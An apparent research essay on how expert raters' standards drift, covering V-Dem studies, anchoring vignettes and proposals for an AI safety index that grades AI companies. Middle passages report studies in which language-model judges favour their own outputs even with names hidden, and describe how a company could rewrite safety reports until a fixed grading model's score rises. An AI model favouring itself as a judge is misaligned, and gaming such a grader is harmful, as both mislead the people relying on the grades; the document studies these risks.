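Little and Meng praised these tests but replied that none of them directly tests for the bias they had proposed. They say the same of a study by Nils Weidmann, a political scientist at the University of Konstanz, who looked at whether experts are more pessimistic when they code after particular events and found no evidence of it. Such a study can show whether a crisis colours the ratings that follow it, but it would miss a gloom that had settled on all experts, whatever had happened in their own countries. (To get at that gloom, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends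 and Expert Perceptions*, ran an experiment on V-Dem's experts instead of searching their records.)

### Coders with different reference points

There is more direct evidence that experts' standards depend on what they compare a case with. For example, V-Dem's historical coders were generous in the years that contemporary experts had also rated. Pemstein and colleagues think this is because most countries were less democratic before 1900, so someone who has been rating the nineteenth century finds 1910 good by comparison.

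New contemporary coders posed a similar problem. Almost all the original coders had rated their country from 1900 to 2012, but their replacements generally started at 2005. If the replacements judged each year only against recent decades, a country's score could change just because one coder had replaced another. Since its 2020 edition, V-Dem has asked new coders to rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 as well. In the years that both groups rated, these new coders have given scores closer to the original coders' than earlier replacements did.

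V-Dem did not assign recruits to the two procedures at random, so part of the improvement may come from differences between the two groups. Little and Meng's argument depends on individual coders changing their standards over time, which neither finding shows. An AI index could adopt V-Dem's remedy with little extra work by having each new reviewer grade a few files from earlier editions before starting on the current ones.

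### Predicting a coder's next rating

Since the 2023 edition, V-Dem has checked new ratings against predictions. The example of Ruth, the invented coder, shows how much this check would detect. She gives a B to companies she judges to be between 60 and 80, and her judgments are typically off by 10 points. If her colleagues' grades place ten companies at about 65, she has a 31% chance of giving each one less than a B. Three such grades would be normal. Eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 500 times, so they would suggest that her standards had changed.

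Now suppose that Ruth's colleagues have also become 20 points stricter. Their grades place the same companies at about 45. Even by her old standards, Ruth would most likely give a company at that level a C, so her eight Cs don't look unusual. The check can't detect a shift that the whole panel shares, because its predictions depend on the panel's own grades.

### Grading old evidence again

All these tests rely on ratings that coders gave during their routine work. The people who run an index can learn more by asking its current coders to re-score an old evidence file using today's standards. The file keeps its original date and leaves out everything that became known later.

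Suppose a company's score for risk assessment falls from 1.0 to 0.4 between two editions, and today's coders give the old file a 0.6. The fall then splits in two:

total fall = (old file then − old file now) + (old file now − new file now)

0.6 = (1.0 − 0.6) + (0.6 − 0.4)

The evidence in the old file hasn't changed, so stricter grading accounts for 0.4 of the fall. Weaker evidence accounts for the other 0.2.

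Small panels limit the precision of this method. If each grade is typically off by half a point, the difference between two grades from the same reviewer is typically off by 0.71. Averaging over five reviewers reduces that error to about 0.32 for a single company, which is still too large for re-scoring to explain one company's fall with any confidence. Averaging over eight companies as well reduces it to about 0.11, provided the errors are independent. Re-scoring could therefore show that a whole panel had tightened its standards by a third of a point.

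Hindsight is a bigger difficulty, because reviewers may remember later news even when it has been removed from the file. *Hindsight bias in expert surveys* looked for this problem in V-Dem's ratings of the years before major democratic crises, and found that coders disagreed significantly more about those years. Knowing about the crisis may have influenced some coders' ratings but not others', though pre-crisis years may also be harder to judge.

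Suppose an AI index has reviewers re-score Alder's old file, and Alder has had a serious accident since the file closed. A reviewer who remembers the accident may read a vague paragraph in the file as a warning sign and give a lower grade. That grade would look like evidence of stricter standards, so the index would understate how much Alder's practices had worsened. The index's staff can check for this by also re-scoring old files from companies that had no accident. If only Alder's grade falls, hindsight is the likelier cause, but if all the grades fall, the standards have probably changed.

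General knowledge about AI is harder to set aside, and it isn't clear that reviewers should try. Someone who knows that models can find thousands of unknown software flaws will expect more of a 2025 security test than reviewers did in 2025. Re-scoring should detect this change in standards.

Memory can also hide drift, because a reviewer who recalls giving a file a D may give it another D to be consistent. Anchoring vignettes largely avoid both problems, since an invented company has no later history to remember.

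Re-scoring is possible only if the index has kept the right records from the beginning.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| Every grade by coder, company, domain and date, under a code that stays the same across editions | To compare coders with their earlier selves and see the effect when one leaves |
| The evidence file exactly as coders saw it, with saved copies of linked pages | To re-score it after companies have edited or deleted the originals |
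| Instructions, grade definitions and background reading | To tell a change in the question from a change in the coder |
| Coders' written reasons and how confident they were | To see whether a lower grade rests on new evidence or a new expectation |
| Corrections, with the original grade beside them | To see who revises, and in which direction |

The Future of Life Institute could re-score its old grading sheets itself and publish only the average shift, which would keep individual grades confidential.

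### A language model as an unchanging coder

Unlike people, who can't help learning from the news, a language model can stay unchanged if someone has a copy of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The people running an index could then use the same model on files from 2025 and 2035. They couldn't rely on a model available only through a company's website, because the company may update or withdraw it.

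Weidmann and colleagues tested two models as democracy coders, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1 70B. They asked each model 54 of V-Dem's expert questions about 171 countries for the year 2023, using V-Dem's wording and giving no examples. V-Dem released its 2023 scores after the models' training data ended, so the models could not repeat them. Within countries, GPT-4o's answers correlated with V-Dem's scores at 0.64 on average, and Llama's at 0.5.

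Each model also had a consistent leaning. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.28 points lower than the experts' on average, and lower in about 80% of countries. Llama's were 0.5 points higher on average, and higher in 97% of countries. The average of the two models came within about 0.1 points of the experts' ratings, but only because they happened to lean in opposite directions. Weidmann and colleagues warn that nobody knows a model's leaning in advance.

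A constant leaning would not affect measurements of change, but these leanings varied with how hard a country was to judge. Both models' ratings were close to the experts' for countries on which the experts agree, such as Denmark, and differed more for countries on which the experts disagree, such as Rwanda and Libya. If a country became harder to judge, an unchanged model's rating could move even though the country had become neither more nor less democratic.

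*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated the exercise on 53 of the questions with newer systems, including GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B. Their agreement with V-Dem may partly be recall, since V-Dem had published the answers before developers trained the models. More worryingly, every model did worse on ratings that had changed since the previous year. A model that had only memorized the previous year's scores would do well on unchanged ratings and miss every change, and measuring change is the reason to use a fixed coder in an index.

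Weidmann and colleagues distinguish coding tasks that give the coder the material from tasks, like V-Dem's, that require the coder to know it already. An AI index with grading sheets supplies the material, so a model would have to read and judge it but not remember it.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a similar kind of judgment in *TASTE*, giving models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. No other model did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

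The human figure somewhat overstates how much the experts agreed. When the ten researchers first rated proposals alone, a given preference matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. After they had discussed their disagreements in pairs, and counting only judgments made with strong confidence, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also requiring a gap of at least two points, on a 1-to-5 scale, between the two proposals. An AI index might copy the discussion stage to reduce careless errors, but reviewers who talk to one another may also arrive at a new standard together.

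A reader of the online version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is reasonable, since the researchers had 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before an hour of discussion. Reviewers and models might do better with a full grading sheet and more time.

A model with the same weights can still give different grades. Fable 5 scored 48% when set to think briefly and 60% at its highest setting. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. An index would need to use the same instructions and effort setting each time, and either keep the files in a fixed order or average over several orders.

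Companies could also learn how to score well with an unchanging grading model. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of experiment plans, one reconstructed from a published paper and the other edited to contain a flaw. Anthropic's Opus 5 picked the sound plan 77.9% of the time. Models tended to prefer a flawed plan if it looked more specific, transparent or conventional. Companies write most of the documents that AI safety reviewers read, and a company with a copy of the grading model could rewrite its safety report until the grade went up.

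Comparing a model's average grade with the panel's would be a poor test of whether it grades well. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that an AI judge's scores can be close to the human average even when the judge does not rank the proposals in the order people prefer.

A frozen model would be more useful for checking changes in the panel's grades than for setting the grades. Suppose the panel's average for risk assessment falls by 0.5 between editions, while a frozen model's average for the same files falls by only 0.1. Either the panel has become stricter or it has noticed something the model missed, and having human reviewers re-score a few old files would help show which. Before relying on the model, the index's staff should alter some files, for example by deleting every mention of a company's outside testing, and check that the grade drops. If it doesn't, the model would probably miss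 a real decline too.

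## Experiments on what sways expert ratings

Re-scoring old files can show that a panel's standards have changed, but not why. To find a cause, researchers have to expose randomly chosen coders to a possible influence and compare their ratings with those of the other coders. Marquardt and colleagues did this with V-Dem's experts to test Little and Meng's suspicion that pessimism about democracy worldwide lowers experts' ratings of the countries they know.

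### Democracy, restaurants and the order of questions

In 2024 Marquardt and colleagues added a short optional survey to V-Dem's annual coding, after registering most of their planned analyses. It drew 334 experts, about 20% of those eligible. The experts said whether democracy had declined or increased over the past decade, both in the world and in their main country of expertise. They also answered the same question about restaurant quality in that country, a topic with no obvious connection to global politics. The team converted the answers to a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), so 0.5 means no change.

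Of the experts surveyed, 88% thought global democracy had declined, and 68% expected it to decline over the next decade. Experts who were more pessimistic about the world also tended to be more pessimistic about their own country. Their view of the world may have influenced their view of their country, or they may have generalized from the country they knew best.

To separate these explanations, the team randomised the order of the questions. About half the experts answered the question about the world first. This served as a prime, a reminder of global decline just before they judged their own country. The others answered both questions about their own country first.

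| Trend over the past decade | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy in own country | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality in own country | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The prime had no statistically significant effect on experts' views of local democracy, but it did make them less positive about restaurants. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can separate global trends from the subject they know well, even if a gloomy thought affects their opinions on other things.

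The numbers don't establish that contrast. The two intervals overlap heavily, and when the team compared the effects directly, the difference was 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12, so the effect on democracy could be as large as the effect on restaurants. The restaurant result is also awkward for V-Dem because it suggests that thinking about the world can affect judgments about one country, much as Little and Meng proposed.

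The prime was also weak, a concern Meng raised with the team. It told the experts nothing new, and experts who have read about democratic decline for years still remember it when a survey asks about restaurants first. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a reminder, whereas Little and Meng were worried about the effect of years of exposure.

The survey could have missed a real effect of the reminder. The team calculated that a survey of this size had an 87% chance of detecting a shift of 0.10 but only a 34% chance of detecting one of 0.05. With the same spread of answers, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.05 would require about 1,060 experts, or 63% of the 1,681 who were eligible. The same chance of detecting a shift of 0.03 would require about 2,900, more than were eligible.

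### How much pessimism would explain the decline

Opinions in a survey matter only if they affect the ratings that V-Dem publishes. Marquardt and colleagues therefore compared each expert's survey answers with the change in that expert's ratings between 2012 and 2023. They scaled the changes so that −1 means a drop from the top category of a question to the bottom, and 1 means the reverse.

On the questions behind the Liberal Democracy Index, the most optimistic answer about the world was associated with a change in ratings 0.09 higher than the most pessimistic answer. For answers about the expert's own country, the difference was 0.16. The team takes this as a sign that experts rely more on local knowledge than on their view of the world. But in Little and Meng's account, pessimism about the world lowers ratings by first making experts more pessimistic about their own country. That would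 also produce a strong link between local opinions and ratings.

The team also simulated ratings from experts with different outlooks, an analysis it had not registered in advance. Simulated experts as pessimistic about the world as those in the survey produced a median change of −0.03, and equally optimistic ones produced +0.04. The team calls this gap of 0.07 roughly three percent of the scale. That is correct for a scale of changes running from −1 to 1, but the gap amounts to more than a quarter of a grade on an ordinary V-Dem question scored from 0 to 4.

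The decline in dispute is also small. The experts' average answer about the world was 0.18, or 0.32 below neutral. Multiplying 0.32 by 0.09 gives 0.029, and these experts' ratings fell by 0.03 on average. If the whole correlation came from gloom lowering ratings, gloom could account for nearly all of the decline they recorded. The effect would also be close in size to the 0.037 fall in V-Dem's worldwide electoral average between 2012 and 2022, though an index and its separate questions aren't strictly comparable.

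The true share is probably much smaller. Some experts may be pessimistic about the world because they have watched their own country decline, and global democracy may really have declined. But the study can't show that pessimism is too weak to matter. Its argument that differences between countries and questions are much larger than the effect of pessimism holds for a single country's score. Averaging across the world cancels out many of those differences, but not a shift that all the experts share.

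The researchers work on V-Dem and have a stake in the answer, but they invited scrutiny. Little and Meng commented on the design, and Little helped choose the vague questions on which bias seemed most likely. On those questions, the figure for views of the world was 0.12 instead of 0.09, a difference well within the margin of error. The study is good evidence that a reminder doesn't sway experts by much, but it doesn't rule out a slow shift of a few hundredths.

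### Engaged experts and national experts

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) compares experts who read more alarming news with those who read less, because no one can randomly assign experts to spend years reading it. It uses data from Bright Line Watch, a group that has monitored threats to American democracy since 2017. The group regularly surveys political scientists at American universities, usually 500 to 1,000 at a time, and a sample of the public. Most of the researchers belong to the group, and they admit that "if there is a problem here, we might be a part of it".

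In October 2022, political scientists who didn't use Twitter rated American democracy at 65 out of 100 on average. The average was 68 among those who used it but didn't post regularly about democracy, and 66 among those who posted about democracy at least weekly, so more exposure didn't go with more pessimism. But people who avoid Twitter still read newspapers, so all three groups may have picked up much the same mood. Experts who often answered the research group's surveys were no more pessimistic than those who rarely did.

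Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also checked whether V-Dem recruits pessimists. In a 2023 survey of 544 political scientists, the 60 whom V-Dem had invited to code gave higher average ratings than the others for 12 of 13 countries. Experts willing to code for V-Dem gave higher ratings than those who were unwilling for all 13. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they were in the opposite direction from the suspected bias.

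These comparisons mostly concern how harsh experts are, not whether they have become harsher. The comparison with the public comes closer to testing that. Experts consistently rated American democracy about ten points higher than the public did, and the gap did not shrink between 2017 and 2023. But the public could have become gloomier at the same time. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias may have set in before their surveys began, and that the surveys might miss a shift shared by the whole profession.

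Ratings can depend more on who the experts are than on what they read. Bush and Platas (2024), in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, invited 220 experts on Ugandan politics to rate the country with Freedom House's 25 questions, and 118 responded. Ugandan experts rated the country about 11 points higher out of 100 than foreign experts did. That gap is more than twice the fall in Freedom House's world average between the mid-2000s and 2022. Uganda's score could therefore drop steeply if a project replaced Ugandan raters with foreign ones, even if nothing in the country had changed.

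When Bush and Platas described an invented country where a man plans to vote for a party that is campaigning freely, Ugandans rated it less free than foreigners did, at 2.5 against 3.3 out of 4. So the gap in ratings of Uganda wasn't simply due to Ugandans being more lenient. Ugandans may have had better information about Uganda, a different idea of democracy or some loyalty to their country, and Bush and Platas found some support for each explanation. They couldn't assign nationality at random, and the Ugandans and foreigners also differed in profession and politics, though the gap remained after adjusting for these differences.

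The pattern in V-Dem's data is less consistent. Across 71 indicators, national experts gave significantly higher ratings than foreign experts on 43, lower ratings on 14 and similar ratings on 14. On a separate question about a country's overall level of democracy, nationals gave ratings about seven points higher, but the gap disappeared when Bush and Platas compared raters of the same country.

An AI panel could have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute grades three Chinese companies, and only one of its seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works at Chinese institutions. The institute explains Chinese regulation to its reviewers so that they don't judge those companies by Western assumptions. If Zeng graded Chinese companies more generously than the others did, his departure could lower those companies' scores, but nobody could tell whether his higher grades came from his nationality, better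 information or personal judgment.

### What a name does to a grade

Researchers have tested whether names affect evaluations of AI, mostly with AI models as the judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 blog posts written by the three models. The posts appeared with no label, with the true author's name or with a false one. The label "Claude" tended to raise scores and "Gemini" tended to lower them, regardless of which model had written the post. Labels shifted votes for the best post by up to 50 percentage points, but they shifted ratings of specific qualities, such as coherence, by no more than 12.

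A vote exaggerates small differences, because a slight change of opinion can switch it from one post to another. Even so, the result is a reason for the AI Safety Index to have reviewers rate specific indicators before they grade a domain.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the safety of a hospital chatbot on a seven-point scale. They varied the model said to power the chatbot and the identity they assigned to GPT-4o, but kept the rest of the chatbot's description the same. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the chatbot 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version 4.57 and the Gemini version 5.12. Changing the assigned identity was therefore enough to reverse which version GPT-4o rated safer.

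Hiding names is a common precaution against bias. *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), a study of what people will pay for AI-written text, labelled the models A to D. But hiding names doesn't remove every bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all the answers without names. On average, each model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. When they repeated the test on 200 of the questions with names visible, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The models were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning. If an AI company drafted its safety report with its own model, and an index used that model as a grader, the company might gain the same advantage even with its name removed.

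Labels affect people too. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), a study of literary style, swapping the labels on human and AI writing moved readers' choices by 13.7 percentage points toward the text labelled as human. None of these experiments had human experts grade AI companies, so we don't know how much, if at all, a company's name would sway a safety panel.

### Experiments an AI index could run

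An index could measure how much a company's name affects ratings by showing reviewers some evidence with the name and some without, and varying which items are named from one reviewer to the next. A full grading sheet would reveal the company, so short extracts, such as a whistleblowing policy or a description of outside testing, would work better. Reviewers should also guess the company after grading each unnamed extract, to show whether removing the name hid its identity.

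If reviewers grade the same extract lower when it carries xAI's name, the company's reputation is affecting its grade. That would help explain a fall like xAI's, which a uniform shift in standards can't account for. The effect of reputation isn't always a bias, since a reviewer who knows that a company has broken earlier promises has reason to doubt a new one. But the index's publisher should then state that it grades companies' records as well as their current practices.

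Varying the order of companies is easier. A reviewer who has just read Anthropic's long account of its testing may find DeepSeek's emptier than if they had read it first. If all reviewers read in the same order, they share that error. Giving each reviewer a different order takes almost no effort and spreads the error across companies, even if nobody analyses the results.

In the closest counterpart to the V-Dem experiment, half the panel would read a summary of recent alarming news about AI, and the other half would read an equally long summary of reassuring news. This would be a stronger contrast than a change in question order. Both halves would then re-score old files, so the experiment wouldn't alter published grades. The news should be accurate but shouldn't concern the companies being graded, since news about them might justify a lower grade. Reviewers should grade only how thorough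 the tests are, because general news about AI can reasonably affect their judgment of whether the tests are adequate.

The Future of Life Institute could also test whether the background material it already provides, such as its summaries of American state laws, affects the panel's grades. Half the panel could grade a few old files before reading the material, and the other half could grade them afterwards.

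### What seven reviewers can show

If three of seven reviewers read the alarming news, a two-sided test based only on the ranking of the reviewers' grades could never reach significance at the usual 5% level, however strong the effect. Seven reviewers can be divided into a group of three and a group of four in 35 ways. Even if the news had no effect, all three who read it would grade lower than the other four by chance once in 35 times, or 2.9%. Including the equally extreme result in the other direction doubles the figure to 5.7%.

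Standard tests that also use the size of the differences do slightly better, but they still need a very large effect. If reviewers' average grades typically vary by half a point, the news would have to lower grades by about 1.35 points, well over a full letter, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Effects in some domains would be even harder to detect, because not every reviewer grades every domain.

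Comparing each reviewer's grades under both conditions is much more efficient, because it removes differences in how strict reviewers are. If names had no effect, the chance of all seven reviewers grading named extracts lower than unnamed ones would be 1 in 128, or 1 in 64 if the test allows for either direction. The method suits names better than news, because reviewers can switch between named and unnamed extracts but can't forget a news summary once they have read it. If they all read the news halfway through, the effects of tiredness or practice could be mistaken for an effect of the news.

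Even this design measures the average effect of names more precisely than the effect on any one company. Suppose each reviewer grades 20 extracts, half of them named, and each grade is typically off by half a point. The estimated average effect across all the extracts would then typically be off by only about 0.08 points. But names may help some companies and hurt others, so the average could be zero even if the effects on individual companies were large. If only two of each reviewer's extracts came from xAI, one named and one not, the estimate for xAI would typically be off by 0.27 points. The panel could reliably detect an effect on xAI only if it was close to a full letter grade.

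A panel of seven can therefore reveal a strong, consistent influence, but a null result would be only weak evidence against a small one. To detect a small influence, an index would need outside graders. If graders typically vary by half a point, detecting a shift of 0.2 points in average grades would take about 200 people split into two groups. Graduate students could do the grading, though they may react differently from reviewers who have spent years thinking about AI risk.

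## Anchoring vignettes as a fixed point for changing standards

Experiments on a small panel rarely show why its standards changed, but an index can still measure how much they changed. To do so, it needs coders to rate the same material in each edition. Anchoring vignettes, the short descriptions of invented cases that V-Dem already uses, suit this better than old evidence files, and coders can rate them regardless of which countries or companies they know.

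### Rating invented people

Anchoring vignettes come from survey research. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) wanted to compare how much influence people in different countries have over their governments. Interviewers asked respondents how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

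The interviewers then asked the same question about five invented people who all lack clean drinking water. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and seems likely to win. Imelda is collecting signatures for a petition. Jane thinks voting for the opposition is futile because the government is certain to win. Toshiro's local leaders could help but put industry first. Moses can't vote, feels that nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

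Moses, the person in the vignette, has the same small amount of say no matter who rates him. If one respondent says he has none and another says he has some, they are using the answer categories differently, and they probably do the same when they rate themselves.

The 2002 surveys covered 430 people in two provinces of China and 551 in three parts of Mexico. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did. Adjusting for the vignettes reversed the result, because the Chinese respondents also gave the invented people higher ratings. Forty percent of them rated their own say below that of Moses, one of the invented people.

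The simplest correction replaces a person's self-rating with its position among that person's ratings of the vignettes. Here are two invented respondents who rate three of the vignettes from 1 (no say) to 5 (unlimited say).

| | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Moses | 2 | 1 |
| Jane | 4 | 2 |
| Alison | 5 | 3 |
| Self | 3 | 2 |
| Corrected position | 3 (between Moses and Jane) | 4 (level with Jane) |

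Three vignettes give seven possible positions, from 1 (below Moses) to 7 (above Alison), and J vignettes give 2J + 1. The first respondent reports more say than the second but has less when both are measured against the same vignettes. Ties make the correction less precise, because a respondent who gives Jane, Alison and themselves the same rating could be at position 4, 5 or 6.

King and colleagues also built a statistical version, which allows for random error and works even if only some respondents rate the vignettes. It assumes that each vignette has the same true level for everybody and that the thresholds vary with a person's country, age, sex and education. The model estimates the thresholds mainly from the vignette ratings and applies them to the self-ratings. A standard model without the vignettes put the Chinese respondents 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans, while the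 model with vignettes put them 0.36 standard deviations below.

No independent measure of political influence exists to confirm this, so the team ran a similar comparison on eyesight, which they could test with an eye chart. On the chart, Chinese respondents had clearly worse vision than Slovak respondents, but the two groups' own reports hardly differed. After the vignette correction, the Chinese respondents' reported vision was 0.46 standard deviations worse. The correction moved the reports in the right direction, but the chart and the reports use scales too different to show whether the size of the correction was right.

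### Two assumptions that often fail

The method requires each person to use the same thresholds for the vignettes as for the real case, which King and colleagues call response consistency. It also requires everyone to understand a vignette as describing the same level of the trait, apart from random error. They call this vignette equivalence, and they found a case where it failed while testing questions about health. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider running 20 kilometres must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only five.

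Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people in England, using 1,782 people's ratings of their memory and concentration and 1,280 people's ratings of their mobility. To test equivalence, they checked whether the perceived gap between two vignettes varied with a person's age, wealth or education, which it should not if everyone understands the vignettes alike. The gap varied for both memory and mobility, even though more than 93% of respondents had ranked the vignettes in the intended order. An index therefore can't rely on correct ranking as proof that its coders understand the vignettes alike.

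To test consistency, the researchers needed other evidence of people's health, such as memory tests and walking speed. They used it to work out the thresholds people applied to themselves, and found that these differed from the thresholds the same people applied to the vignettes. For example, people under 65 who weren't working were more likely than others with the same test scores to report problems with memory or concentration, but they were no stricter when rating the people in the vignettes. They may have wanted to justify not having a job, which would affect only what they reported about themselves.

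This test assumes that the measurements capture every real difference in health. A weaker test without that assumption still rejected consistency for mobility, but not for memory and concentration.

Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior*, found that the assumptions also failed in comparisons between countries at eight sites in Africa and Asia, although people within some of the countries did understand the vignettes alike. Because such violations are common, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, tried replacing the text with pictures.

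These failures matter less for measuring drift than for comparing people. Suppose Ruth, the hypothetical coder, always rates invented companies half a grade more leniently than real ones. Her vignette ratings then make her look more lenient with real companies than she is, but if she lowers those ratings by 0.3 between editions, her standards have still risen by 0.3. The method requires only that the half-grade difference stay constant, much as a constant bias cancels out when Little and Meng compare scores over time. None of the three studies tested whether it does, because none followed the same people's standards over time.

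### How V-Dem uses vignettes

V-Dem's vignettes describe an imaginary country in an unspecified year. The project began using them in its 2015/2016 update, when it showed 116 vignettes to 599 experts, according to Coppedge and colleagues. They now cover essentially every question that V-Dem's experts answer. Rating them is optional, and an expert who agrees typically receives vignettes for a random 20% of the questions in their surveys. Pemstein and colleagues report that the response rate among returning experts has often approached 80%.

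Vignette writers try to place each vignette near the boundary between two grades, where it is most informative. The three invented coders, Ruth, Tomas and Ines, would all give an A to a company at 95, so that vignette would not show how their standards differ. A company at 65 gets a B from Ruth and Ines but a C from Tomas.

V-Dem's measurement model treats a vignette like a real country in a given year, except in where it centres the prior. V-Dem spaces the centres for vignettes evenly from −1.5 to 1.5, according to the boundary between grades that each vignette was written to straddle. A question with five grades has four boundaries, so the centres would be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The prior has the same spread as for real countries, so the ratings can still shift the estimate for a vignette that coders read differently from its writer.

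Coders often read the same vignette differently. Vieira (2024), in *A Pilot Study using Anchoring Vignettes and the Rasch Probabilistic Model*, examined how 142 V-Dem coders rated the lowest and highest vignettes for seven questions on public debate and policy. A rating counted as correct if it was the grade on either side of the intended boundary. On average, 70% of the coders were correct, but the figure ranged from 87% for one vignette to 51% for another. The vignette with the lowest figure was meant to show a country with almost no independent public debate, but about half the coders put it in one of the top four of six grades.

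Those coders may have been lenient, which vignettes are meant to detect, or the text may have been unclear. The share of correct ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. Vieira also found that some vignettes worked differently for coders from different continents, which suggests that equivalence may not hold. V-Dem reviews its vignettes after every update and writes new ones for questions where experts ranked the existing ones inconsistently. In 2018 it replaced around 20% of the worst-performing vignettes.

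All of this mainly helps V-Dem align its coders with one another and does little about drift. If an expert rated the same vignette lower in 2025 than in 2017, the model, which keeps each coder's thresholds fixed, would treat the difference as error. Detecting drift requires coders to rate the same vignettes again in later editions and someone to compare the averages.

V-Dem may already have the data for such a comparison. If some vignettes have stayed unchanged since 2016, researchers could check whether their average ratings have fallen. V-Dem randomly chooses which questions' vignettes each expert sees, so each year's ratings should represent the experts who agreed to take part that year. However, the group of experts has partly changed, and the comparison would miss any shift before 2016. It would still test Little and Meng's suspicion more directly than the searches of V-Dem's ordinary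 ratings did. Outsiders could attempt it, since V-Dem gave Vieira its vignette responses on request.

Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, had 93 patients with psoriasis or multiple sclerosis rate 16 vignettes about invented patients, then rate them again three to six months later. Individual ratings were unstable. On a scale from 0 to 100, the change in a patient's rating of the same vignette typically varied by about 21 points, and agreement between the two rounds never exceeded 0.55, where 1 is perfect. But the changes mostly cancelled out. The averages for 13 of the 16 vignettes did not change significantly, and the mean change across all 16 was less than two points.

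Topp and colleagues conclude that vignettes may be unsuitable for detecting changes in patients' standards. That is fair for an individual patient, but an index needs only the panel's average, which varies much less. A small panel would still have trouble detecting such changes. If AI reviewers were as inconsistent as these patients, the average change in seven reviewers' ratings of one vignette would typically be off by about eight points out of 100, or 0.3 on a four-point scale. Experts who read carefully should be more consistent, but nobody has measured by how much.

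### Three vignettes for an AI index

Topp and colleagues first wrote vignettes that covered eight aspects of health at once, and people who tried them found them too long to keep in mind. An AI index should likewise write separate vignettes for each domain. The three below are for testing before release, and all begin with the same words:

*The company is about to release a chatbot to the public. With its help, people without training can break into computer systems that have known, unrepaired flaws. The chatbot cannot discover new flaws.*

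| Company | Rest of the description |
|---|---|
| Cedar | Two employees spent three days trying to get dangerous answers from the chatbot. They kept no records. The company published a one-page statement that the chatbot is safe. |
| Maple | The company's safety team spent three weeks testing how well the chatbot assists cyberattacks, and published the results. A paid contractor tested an earlier version for five days. Nobody compared the chatbot's help with what people can find through a web search. |
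| Willow | The safety team spent eight weeks on tests, including an experiment that compared people using the chatbot with people using only a web search. Two unpaid outside groups tested the final version for four weeks and published their findings without needing the company's approval. The company delayed the release to fix a weakness that they found. |

Cedar is meant to show weak practice, Maple middling and Willow strong, but reviewers wouldn't be told this. They would grade the three in random order, on the same scale they use for the real companies.

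Grading Cedar could have helped explain why DeepSeek's and Alibaba's grades for risk assessment fell from a D to an F in the AI Safety Index, though neither company showed much risk assessment in either edition. If the reviewers had also given Cedar a D in 2025 and an F in 2026, stricter standards would be the likely cause. A vignette that got an F from the start would not help, because its grade could not fall. If the reviewers gave even Willow only a B, their strictness would help explain why no real company has an A overall.

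Now suppose a panel grades Alder, the invented company from earlier examples, along with the vignettes in two editions.

| | First edition | Second edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Maple | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| Willow | 3.3 | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Alder | 2.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |

The vignettes haven't changed, so their fall measures the change in the panel's standards:

change in grade = change in standards + everything else

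−0.5 = −0.3 − 0.2

That leaves 0.2 to explain. Alder may have tested less, or it may have disclosed less about its testing. The difference could also be random error, or the reviewers could have lost trust in Alder in particular. A vignette can't detect that loss of trust, because the reviewers have no history with Maple. Vignettes would therefore help less in explaining a fall like xAI's, if xAI's reputation was part of the cause, than a fall across the whole table.

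King and colleagues give a formula that also handles coders who stretch or compress the scale. In a simplified case without random error, a company's position between two vignettes is

position = (company − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

Alder was 23% (0.3/1.3) of the way from Maple to Willow in the first edition and 8% (0.1/1.3) in the second, so it declined even by the panel's new standards.

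The average shift can mislead if the vignettes move by different amounts. Suppose Maple had fallen by 0.5, and Cedar and Willow by 0.2 each. The average would still be 0.3, but Alder would be as far above Maple as before. Stricter standards for middling companies could then explain its whole fall. An uneven pattern may also mean that the reviewers' priorities have changed. For instance, they might now care more about comparisons with a web search, which Maple lacks.

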